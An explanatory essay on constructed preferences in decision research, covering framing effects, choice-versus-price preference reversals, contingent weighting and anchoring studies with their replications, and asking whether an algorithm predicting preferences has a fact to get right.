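# Constructed Preferences and Whether There Is a Fact for a Predictor to Get Right

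## Preferences, questions and predictions

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question about it, based on whatever the question makes prominent. A settled preference exists before anyone asks and stays the same across equivalent ways of asking. Psychologists found early signs of construction in the late 1960s, in experiments with simple gambles. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic counted the idea among the main themes of two decades of decision research.

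A predictor is any algorithm that outputs what a particular person prefers or will answer. It may pick a viewer's next film, or fill in a survey in place of someone whose earlier answers it has. The common claim that such an algorithm can know someone's preferences better than that person does can be true only if there is a preference to know, and research on how preferences are constructed casts doubt on this for at least some preferences.

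### Rankings that choices reveal

In everyday speech, a preference can be a liking, a priority or a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word more narrowly, for a person's subjective rating of one thing above another. Economists add two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Suppose Ana can have tea, coffee or cocoa. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of these drinks, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. If she has no idea how two of the drinks compare, her preferences are incomplete. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers one drink to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. When both conditions hold, the drinks can be ranked from best to worst, with ties allowed, and an economist can give each drink a number, called its utility, such that Ana always chooses a drink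 with the highest utility among those on offer.

The usual argument for transitive preferences is that people without them lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she prefers. She brings A to a dealer, who swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

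Economists can't observe a person's ranking of options, so they infer it from choices. Under the rule in the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, if Ana takes tea when she could have had coffee, she reveals that she finds tea at least as good. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists instead kept treating a preference as something in the person's mind that explains the choice. The claim about algorithms depends on this mental version, because if a preference were just a choice, an algorithm could predict the choice, but there would be no underlying preference for it to know better than the chooser does.

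### What scoring a predictor assumes

A preference ranking inferred from people's answers is reliable only if the way the questions were asked did not produce it. This assumption consists of two principles, and standard theories of rational choice require both.

Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. Slovic explains it by analogy with weighing. The heavier of two objects is the same whether one compares them on a pan balance or weighs each separately and compares the readings. Choosing between two options corresponds to using the balance, and pricing or rating each option corresponds to weighing each object separately. With preferences, the two methods can disagree. People often choose one gamble over another but put the higher price on the gamble they turned down, which researchers call a preference reversal.

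Description invariance requires that a person rank options the same way under equivalent wordings. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compare this to viewing two mountains, where the judgment of which is taller should not depend on where the viewer stands.

Anyone who scores a predictor against people's answers relies on both principles, usually without saying so. The test hides some of the answers and counts how many of them the algorithm guesses correctly. A high count shows that the algorithm can predict those answers. To conclude that it has also captured people's preferences, one must assume that a different wording, or asking for prices instead of choices, would have produced the same ranking. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, described a similar assumption, that people have reasonably well-defined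 opinions and that questions are neutral tools for bringing them out, as an article of faith among students of value.

### One disease, two wordings

The best-known evidence against description invariance is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students in a classroom. They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would probably kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72 per cent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story, but with the programmes described by how many people would die. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C.

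Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 to die, so programmes A and C are the same, as are B and D. A framing effect is a change in choice that comes from rewording the options without changing their content.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the change by what people count from. The word "saved" invites them to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "die" invites them to start from none and count losses. In both directions, they argue, each further life adds a little less than the one before. Some rough arithmetic shows what follows. Let the value of a number of lives be that number raised to the power 0.88, the figure that the two researchers later estimated for the typical person. Then 200 lives saved for certain are worth about 106, and a one-in-three chance of 600 is worth about 93, so the sure programme wins. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths weigh about 195 and a two-in-three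 chance of 600 deaths about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. (Their full theory, prospect theory, also adjusts the probabilities.)

The effect has held up, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 experiments of this type, in which people chose the sure option 63 per cent of the time when the options were worded as gains and 41 per cent when they were worded as losses. In the autumn of 2020, however, 1,000 Americans were given a version about real coronavirus restrictions, and *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a gap of about five points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the other replications from that year, which Gaines also collects, did find the effect.

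A more awkward objection is that the two wordings may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader could take it to mean "at least 200". Someone who reads it that way can prefer Programme A to Programme C without being inconsistent. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 US adults with four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the classic incomplete wording, participants took the gamble in 23.8 per cent of choices about gains and 47.5 per cent of choices about losses. When the descriptions of both options included the good and bad outcomes, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 per cent. Incomplete wording therefore seems to account for more than half of the gap. A difference of about ten points remains between descriptions that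 are equivalent, which earlier and much smaller studies had mostly missed.

A crude predictor that outputs "the sure programme" for everybody would have been right for about 72 per cent of Tversky and Kahneman's students who read about lives saved, and about 22 per cent of those who read about deaths. The programmes were the same for both groups, and presumably so was the kind of student. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22) would have taken the sure programme when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths. For these students, "prefers the sure programme" is true or false only once someone has picked the wording.

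Wording is one of several influences. The default effect is people's tendency to end up with whichever option applies if they do nothing. An anchor is a previously seen number that pulls a judgment towards it.

### Three umpires

In 1990 Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old baseball story to sort out what findings like these imply about preferences, and Slovic opened his own review with the passage. Three umpires discuss how they call pitches. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

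Each umpire stands for a view of what a preference is. One view is that a preference is like body temperature, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, and which people report as best they can, sometimes wrongly. Another is that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third is that people form a preference only when they answer, so none existed before. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence on preference reversals fitted this third view best.

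The three views differ on whether an algorithm can know a person's preferences better than the person does. To do so, it needs a better record of matching a fact that holds whatever either of them says. If people report their preferences with error, an algorithm can have the better record. If people know their preferences without error, it can at most equal their record. If making the call creates the preference, neither has anything to match before the call.

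Suppose a person has never compared two options, A and B. One way of asking would lead them to rank A above B, and an equivalent way would lead them to rank B above A. Before anyone asks, an algorithm outputs "A above B". What would make this output correct, and what would it take for the algorithm to know the preference better than the person does? The output might correctly forecast the reply to one particular question, and it could match other things, but forecasting a reply well is not obviously the same as knowing a preference. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) ask, if different procedures produce different orderings, "how can preferences be defined and in what sense do they exist?"

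Whether a predictor has a fact to get right depends largely on why the person has no ranking yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several cases. Sometimes the person merely lacks information or has not thought about it, and would arrive at exactly one ranking if they did. An algorithm might well predict that ranking first, and there would be a fact for it to get right. In other cases the person could arrive at any of several rankings, and nothing settles beforehand which one it will be. A person may also never manage to make some comparisons, such as whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

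### Liquorice and wetlands

It seems easy to find out whether someone likes liquorice. A person who has eaten it remembers the taste, so asking them directly, offering them a bowl of mixed sweets and requesting a mark out of ten should all give the same answer. If someone has never tried it, an algorithm might predict from their dislike of aniseed and fennel that they will hate it, and eating one sweet would test the prediction. If the prediction is right, the algorithm has identified a fact about the person that they did not yet know.

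Economists might ask the same person what they would pay to protect a wetland, because nobody buys a marsh's flood protection or its birds in a shop, and governments still want a figure to compare with the cost of protecting it. In this method, called contingent valuation, they describe an imaginary market and ask people what they would pay in it. *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies* (Bateman, Langford and colleagues, 1995) used it for the Norfolk Broads, a wetland in eastern England that salt water from the North Sea threatens to flood. In 2,897 usable interviews, people were asked what they would pay in extra taxes over the coming year to prevent the flooding. Some respondents had to name a sum unaided. Others heard a sum and said yes or no, after which the interviewer doubled or halved it and asked again.

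The people who had to name their own sum were markedly unsure of it. Those who only had to say yes or no to a proposed sum were much less unsure, but Bateman and colleagues could not rule out that the proposed sum affected the reply. Someone who has never considered what the Broads are worth to them may use that sum as an anchor. Most earlier studies comparing the two formats had found higher averages with yes-or-no questions, and none had found the reverse.

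People may still have had a figure in mind. A respondent with a settled value might name a low sum in the hope that others will pay, and Bateman and colleagues take that possibility seriously. But there is a reason to doubt that people have a settled figure for wetlands in particular. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, arrange goods by how much experience people have of buying them, from groceries through appliances, cars and houses to clean air and wilderness. Towards the far end, they argue, people may care a great deal about a good without having a monetary value for it, and the survey question then creates the sum. They therefore want survey designers to think of themselves as architects who help to build a value, rather than, as is usual, archaeologists who dig one up. If the survey builds the value, it is harder to say what a predictor of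 the sum would be wrong about than if the value already existed.

Gregory and colleagues do not conclude that people have no values at all in such matters. They describe an experiment in which researchers asked people how serious a loss to society various deaths were, from alcoholism to nuclear accidents, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for some people and $10,000 for others, but the multiples barely differed. An alcohol-caused death was rated at 0.91 of the larger sum and 0.89 of the smaller, and across 34 causes of death the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. The implied dollar losses were therefore about a hundred times as large in the group given the larger standard. Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations, but on theirs, an algorithm could be right about which deaths these people thought worse, and by how much, even though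 they had no dollar figure in mind for it to predict.

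## Why choosing and pricing give opposite rankings

In the study of deaths, the question changed people's dollar figures but had little effect on their ranking. With gambles, people can rank the options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. Economists and psychologists have tried for decades to explain or eliminate these preference reversals.

### A balcony in Las Vegas

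In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether the reversals they had seen among college students would also appear among people gambling with their own money. For ten weeks, a professional dealer ran the experiment as a game on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using a roulette wheel to settle the bets. Forty-four people finished at least one game, which took between one and four hours. They included seven casino dealers, a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

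In the first half of the game, players chose between two bets at a time. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win (the safer bet) and the other a small chance of a big one (the long shot). A typical pair looked like this:

- Safer bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- Long shot: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

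Both bets win an average of 9 chips per play. The safer bet has an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, so its average is 11 − 2 = 9. The long shot has a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5, so its average is about 13.2 − 4.2 = 9.

In the second half, players saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then spun the wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, the player had to play the bet. Under these rules, players do best by naming the price they think the bet is worth, because their price decides only whether a sale happens, not how much they receive. A player who thinks a bet is worth 9 chips but asks for 12 will miss an offer of 10 and have to play the bet instead.

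For the pair above, Slovic reports that players chose the two bets about equally often but put the higher price on the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. Among players who had chosen the safer bet, the figure was 87 per cent, so a player's choice gave almost no help in predicting which bet they would price higher.

The other pairs gave similar results. Across all the pairs in which both bets were worth having, players chose the safer bet 229 times out of 484, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they asked more for the long shot. They chose the long shot in the other 255 cases, and asked more for the safer bet in only 25 of them (10 per cent). Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that no reasonable assumption about how often players make mistakes explains this difference.

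Players might have asked high prices on purpose, either because they were haggling out of habit or because they had come to gamble and didn't want to sell. Lichtenstein and Slovic could check this because half of the bets were mirror images of the others, with wins and losses swapped, so that players could expect to lose. For these bets, players mostly said how much they would pay to avoid playing. The mirror image of the long shot above offers a 10 in 12 chance of winning 5 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of losing 79. Players chose a bet of this kind over its partner 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76 per cent) they then gave it the lower price, which usually meant offering more to avoid it. Lichtenstein and Slovic point out that someone who wanted to keep playing would have offered little to get out of such bets, which would have made reversals less likely.

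Their own explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win, then adjusting down for the odds and the possible loss. They adjust too little, so a bet with a prize of 79 chips gets a high price. When they choose, they have no such starting point. The two researchers had already proposed this in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, which reported three laboratory experiments. An arbitrary number unrelated to the bet can also act as a starting point, or anchor.

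### Economists try to make it disappear

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott thought that the psychologists had probably made a mistake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen reasons why the reversals might not matter to economic theory, including that psychologists had run the studies, which might have led participants to behave oddly. Grether and Plott paid people according to their decisions, controlled for the order of the tasks and for winnings along the way, let people say that they were indifferent, tested for bargaining and ran the sessions themselves, but the reversals persisted. They wrote that, taken at face value, such data suggest that people are not maximising anything even in very simple choices.

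Other economists tried stronger measures, which Slovic reviews. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other, so that inconsistent answers would cost participants more. Reilly put the money on the desk in front of participants and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number. Knez and Smith let people trade the bets with one another and still found reversals.

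Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien went further and charged people for inconsistency, but participants still reversed their preferences. Suppose Ana picks the safer bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at 14 chips and the safer bet at 8. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 14 chips, let her swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buy the safer bet back for 8. Ana is now 6 chips poorer and has no bet. The experimenter can repeat these trades, so Ana is a money pump, like the stamp collector.

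In the 1990s Chu and Chu and, separately, Cox and Grether got rid of the pattern with markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used a second-price auction, in which the winner trades at the second-best bid and so has no reason to misstate what a bet is worth to them. In the first round the usual reversals appeared, whether or not money was at stake. After five rounds, bids mostly agreed with choices, and the remaining reversals no longer ran mainly in one direction. Other participants priced the bets individually, under selling rules like those in the casino. Their answers were similar to the auction bidders' in the first round but different in the fifth, which suggests that practice without a market isn't enough.

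Some economists take these results to mean that markets help people discover preferences they already had. Whether or not they are right, an algorithm that learns from surveys or purchases will often learn from people who answered once, with nobody correcting them.

### A cash option between the two prices

A reversal can come about in two ways. If Ana's prices measure the same thing as her choices, she is indifferent between the safer bet and 8 chips, and between the long shot and 14 chips. But she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, so she should also prefer 8 chips to 14, which she does not. Her preferences would then be intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle. If her prices do not measure the same thing as her choices, procedure invariance fails. Braga (2003) observes in *Preference Reversal* that either would be a major departure from the traditional theory of rational choice.

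Circular preferences would be strange, but Ana could hold them steadily however anyone asked, so an algorithm could be right or wrong about each comparison. If procedure invariance fails, her preference between the same two options depends on whether she chooses between them or names prices for them.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two possibilities by adding a sum of cash as a third option. They analysed people who had reversed and whose two prices lay on either side of that sum. For Ana, the sum could be 10 chips. She now makes two more choices, between the long shot and 10 chips and between the safer bet and 10 chips, which gives four possible results.

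| Long shot or 10 chips? | Safer bet or 10 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10 chips | Intransitive preferences |
| 10 chips | 10 chips | Long shot overpriced |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet underpriced |
| 10 chips | Safer bet | Long shot overpriced and safer bet underpriced |

In the top row, both of Ana's prices are consistent with her choices. She asked 14 chips for the long shot and chooses it over 10 chips, and she asked 8 for the safer bet and chooses 10 chips over it. Since she also chose the safer bet over the long shot, her choices form a cycle. In the next row, she asked 14 chips for the long shot but chooses 10 chips over it, so her price for that bet is inconsistent with her choice.

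Between 40 and 50 per cent of the responses were reversals, about the usual rate. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90 per cent were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions in the same year with a somewhat different method.

Several economists had hoped to explain reversals by relaxing a standard axiom of choice. Loomes and Sugden, and separately Fishburn, built theories without transitivity. On these figures, such theories could explain about a tenth of the cases. Others gave up less central axioms, such as independence, which requires that the preference order of two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that giving up these axioms does not adequately explain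 the reversals either.

"Overpriced" here means only that the price is high compared with what the person chooses. The data would fit equally well if Ana priced the long shot correctly and then undervalued it when choosing. The cash option shows that prices and choices are inconsistent, but not which of them reflects her real preference, or whether either does.

Random error plays some part. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, replicated the standard pattern and timed people as they chose. Choices that were part of a reversal took significantly longer than the others. They explain reversals by a combination of overpricing and noisy evaluation, meaning that people have only an imprecise sense of what each bet is worth. A slow choice may mean that the bets seemed nearly equal, so some of the people who reversed might have chosen differently a minute later.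 Their choices would be close to random, and so hard to predict even leaving prices aside.

### Why prices favour the bigger prize

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman explain the overpricing by scale compatibility, meaning that an attribute of an option gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in money, but a chance of winning is not. Converting an 11 in 12 chance into dollars requires an extra mental step, which takes effort and introduces error, so the chance may count for less. Answering in dollars also draws attention to the dollar amounts in the question.

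If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. In an experiment that Slovic reports, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave people some bets with cash prizes and others with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or a dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41 per cent with cash to 24 per cent with the other prizes. That supports compatibility, but 24 per cent is still a lot, so something else must also cause reversals.

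The same explanation applies when the options carry no risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74 per cent took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75 per cent named a larger sum for the later one. More than half of the participants reversed their ranking, again mainly because they put a high price on the option that paid more.

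Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record how long participants spent on each piece of information. When people produced reversals, they spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs while pricing than while choosing, but the difference was small when they did not reverse.

### More lives or less money

Compatibility explains why money counts for more in a price. Other research found that the attribute people consider most important counts for more in a choice. In a 1975 study, Slovic asked people to fill in a number that would make two options equal in value, a response mode called matching. The options included typists described by speed and accuracy, and baseball players described by batting average and home runs. In a later session, people chose between the options they had matched. Their choices should have been roughly random, since the options were supposed to be equally good,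 but they tended to take the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as the more accurate typist.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, generalised this as the prominence hypothesis, which holds that the more important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching. In their best-known test, about 600 people die in traffic accidents each year, and a ministry is considering two road safety programmes. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year. Programme Y would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million.

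Of the people who chose between the programmes, 67 per cent took X, which saves more lives but costs more for each life saved. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they should choose. For example, someone who writes that X would be as good as Y at a cost of $40 million should choose Y when X costs $55 million. By this test only 4 per cent favoured X. Different people answered the two versions, but if the groups were alike, at least 63 per cent (67 minus 4) would choose X but favour Y when filling in the missing number.

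Tversky, Sattath and Slovic describe such results with models in which the trade-off between attributes depends on the response mode. In a simple form, the value of an option with attributes x and y is:

V(x, y) = α·F(x) + β·G(y)

F and G convert the attributes, here deaths and dollars, into values, and they are the same in every response mode. The weights α and β differ between choice and matching. Under the prominence hypothesis, if x is the more important attribute, α/β is larger in choice than in matching.

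In the highway problem, Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Y and costs $43 million more. Suppose, for simplicity, that each death counts equally and so does each dollar. A person should then pick X if 70α is greater than 43β, or if α/β is greater than about 0.61, which means that preventing a death is worth more than about $610,000 to them. Suppose Ana's ratio is 0.8 when she chooses and 0.4 when she matches. When she chooses, preventing the 70 extra deaths is worth $56 million to her, more than the $43 million it costs, so she takes X. When she matches, it is worth only $28 million. She therefore writes that X should cost $40 million, which is Y's $12 million plus $28 million. This is less than X's actual cost of $55 million, so the researcher records her as favouring Y.

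Someone might arrive at $40 million by working out that Programme Y saves 30 lives for $12 million, or $400,000 a life, and that 100 lives at that rate cost $40 million. A person who has to produce a number needs some such rate of exchange between lives and dollars, but one who only has to choose can take the programme that saves more lives, which is also easier to defend to other people. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic similarly suggest that choosing encourages qualitative reasoning and matching encourages quantitative reasoning.

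Later work extended the effect to other response modes. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or gave a money value. Ratings fell in between. Fischer and Hawkins take this as evidence that qualitative tasks prompt qualitative reasoning. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* instead proposes that the goal of the task explains the effect, because people rely more on the most important attribute when they have to tell options apart, as in choice, than when they have to make them equal, as in matching.

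Prominence may also help explain the casino bets, since pricing a bet is a kind of matching in which the player looks for a sum of money as good as the bet. If the chance of winning is the more important attribute, it should weigh more when people choose than when they set a price, which favours the safer bet in choice. Compatibility adds weight to the prize when they set a price. Both explanations predict the same reversals, so reversals between gambles alone do not separate them well.

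They can combine in decisions about public goods too. In a study Slovic describes, Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland asked people about an improvement in air quality and an upgrade to a computer. In 41 per cent of cases, people chose the cleaner air but put the higher money value on the computer, as the researchers had predicted. People have nobler reasons for choosing cleaner air, while their fairly clear idea of what a better computer costs affects the price they put on it. A government that wants to know how much its citizens care about clean air would get opposite rankings from the two methods.

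### Two accurate predictors

Suppose that one company trains an algorithm on people's choices between bets and another trains one on the prices people give those bets, and that both algorithms predict perfectly. For the 484 pairs of favourable bets in the casino results, the choice algorithm would rank the safer bet higher 229 times and the price algorithm only 69 times. Their rankings would differ for 210 pairs, or 43 per cent, even though neither algorithm had made an error.

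If the first company used its own data to test the second company's algorithm, the algorithm would match people's choices only 57 per cent of the time, when a program that always guessed "long shot" would score 53. The second company would have no reason to worry, since its algorithm gets every price right. Even a program that always put the higher price on the long shot would be right about 86 per cent of the prices.

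More data of the same kind would not make the two algorithms agree, because their disagreement does not come from error. Averaging them would not help either. If Ana picks the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, an average that rates the bets as equal is wrong about both her choice and her prices.

A single algorithm could do better by taking the response mode as an input. The contingent weighting formula is a simple model of this kind, with one pair of weights for choosing and another for matching. With enough answers of each kind, an algorithm could learn both pairs. It could then forecast which bet Ana will pick and which she will price higher. Someone who asked it which bet she prefers would still have to say which of those two forecasts they wanted.

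## How an arbitrary first answer becomes consistent

An algorithm that forecasts only prices avoids the conflict between prices and choices, and it may do well because the prices a person gives are usually consistent with each other. For example, people ask more for a larger box of chocolates than for a smaller one. This consistency can arise without a settled preference. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that an irrelevant number can shift the first price a person gives, and that later prices are then consistent with the first.

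### Social security digits and a cordless keyboard

In a market research course at MIT's business school, the researchers showed 55 students six products with an average shop price of about $70. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. A random device decided which of the two answers counted, and some students did buy products. The table gives the average offer for four of the products, with the students sorted into fifths by their digits.

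| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest digits offered about three times as much as students with the lowest, although the digits have nothing to do with keyboards or wine. Yet all five groups offered more for the keyboard than the trackball and more for the rare wine than the average one, as did more than 95 per cent of the individual students. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

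They suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose Ana would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Because $25 lies inside both ranges, she could answer either way about the average bottle. She says yes, and her later answers follow from that one. When asked about the rare bottle, she says yes again, because if the average wine is worth at least $25, the better one must be worth more.

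### Sounds with no market price

Some of the students may not have known what a trackball was worth to them because they had never used one. To rule out this explanation, Ariely and colleagues had everyone listen to an unpleasant sound, a high-pitched scream played over headphones, before naming any price for it. No shop sells such a sound, so nobody could rely on its usual price.

The 132 participants, mostly MIT students, were split into three groups. One group was told they would have to say whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another was told the same about 50 cents, and the third saw no sum. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each, under selling rules like those in the Las Vegas casino. On average, the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents, the 10-cent group for 40, and the group that saw no sum for 44. Every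 group asked for more money to hear longer sounds (28, 49 and 66 cents on average), and the ratios between the prices for the three durations did not differ between groups. The groups' prices did not move closer together over the nine rounds.

The next experiment used longer sounds and payments ten times as high. Both the digits and the order of the questions mattered. Some of the 90 students priced the sounds from shortest to longest, and the rest from longest to shortest.

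| Order of questions | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

In both orders, the average price rises sensibly with the length of the sound. But the first prices, $3.78 and $5.16, are fairly close together, even though one sound is six times as long as the other. The students seem to have had little idea where to start, but they then adjusted in the right direction. As a result, the average price of the same ten-minute sound was $5.16 or $7.15, depending on what came before it.

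In another experiment, the first number students saw affected their prices more than a later one did, even though the first had come with a different sound. The 44 students priced three different sounds and considered a hypothetical offer before each one. Some saw offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the others saw them in reverse. For the third sound, the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just seen 90. Those who had started at 90 asked for 63, although they had just seen 10. If the students had treated the numbers as hints about what a sound was worth, the later number should have counted as much as the earlier one.

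A market did not remove the effect of the first number either. Small groups of students bid against one another, and the three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Groups that had first considered 10 cents asked for 67 cents on average to hear a minute of the sound, and groups that had considered a dollar asked for $2.11. Over nine rounds the bids within each group converged, but the difference between the two kinds of group remained. The level the bidders converged on depended on a number the experimenter had shown them. This counts against the view, which some economists base on auctions that eliminated preference reversals, that markets uncover existing preferences.

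At the end of the experiment with the longer sounds, students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by seconds or buying spoiled milk, and their digits had no detectable effect on where they placed it. So they may have had a settled view of how unpleasant the sound was, but not of how to express that in dollars. Anchors can also affect answers given in units other than money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people in Berkeley whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or hear the sound for one minute, and asked others the same question with three minutes. The first group would later put up with an average of 82 seconds of sound to avoid the drink, and the second with 162.

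### Later experimenters found much less

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure with UCLA students, using a random number from a computer in place of the social security digits. In their first experiment, 79 people named selling prices for six goods, including a keyboard and a box of chocolates. For five of the goods, people with the highest numbers asked for 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as people with the lowest, differences that could easily be due to chance. The ratio was about three, as at MIT, only for a financial calculator. When another 78 people named buying prices, those with the highest numbers offered slightly less than those with the lowest for five of the six goods. Simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, showed no effect among 108 people. The correlation between a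 person's number and their price was never above 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 at MIT.

Fudenberg and colleagues also list other tests of the effect. Bergman and co-workers found a smaller effect for six common goods. Simonson and Drolet found a moderate effect on buying prices and none on selling prices. Alevy and co-workers found none when people bid for peanuts and sports cards outside the laboratory, and Tufano found none for a bad-tasting drink. The results may differ because people don't see social security digits as random. In an earlier study by Chapman and Johnson, a third of participants thought the digits were informative.

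The sounds fared no better. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran the experiment with 10 and 50 cents and found a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance. They use the case to explain why a striking first result deserves caution. The probability that a statistically significant finding is true is

P = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

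Here the prior is the probability that the effect exists, judged before the study, and power is the chance that the study detects a real effect. Suppose the prior is 10 per cent, power is 80 per cent and the false-positive rate is the usual 5 per cent. Then P is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent. A second study of the same power would change P a great deal, raising it to about 97 per cent if it succeeds and lowering it to about 27 per cent if it fails.

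Anchoring in general is not in doubt. In a classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, and the number it landed on pulled people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of all kinds of anchoring, reports a large effect even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports an average gap of 0.82 standard deviations between people given high and low anchors. But both versions report smaller or no effects when the anchor is a random number and when people have money at stake, and both conditions held in the MIT experiment with keyboards and wine. In the meta-analysts' own follow-up study of 1,968 people, incentives made no difference, so the randomness may matter more than the money. The earlier version also reports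 that anchors have less effect on people who know the subject.

For ordinary goods, a random number probably changes the prices people state by a modest amount, if at all, and not by a factor of three. For simple lotteries it seems to have no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues think familiarity is the reason. If so, prices could be most arbitrary for things people have no experience of pricing, such as the screaming sound or the Norfolk Broads, although the effects were also weak in the replications with unpleasant experiences. Even when a random number doesn't change a price, that price may not be settled, since people may construct it from something else, such as what the shop charges.

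### How choosing steadies later choices

Practice also makes answers more consistent, with or without an anchor. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, gave 39 students twelve sets of three microwave ovens, which differed in price, capacity and power. The students picked one oven from each set and afterwards rated all six ovens that had appeared. They passed over an oven they later rated higher in 60 per cent of their picks in the first six rounds and 49 per cent in the last six. With practice, the students also decided faster and became surer of how much weight each feature deserved.

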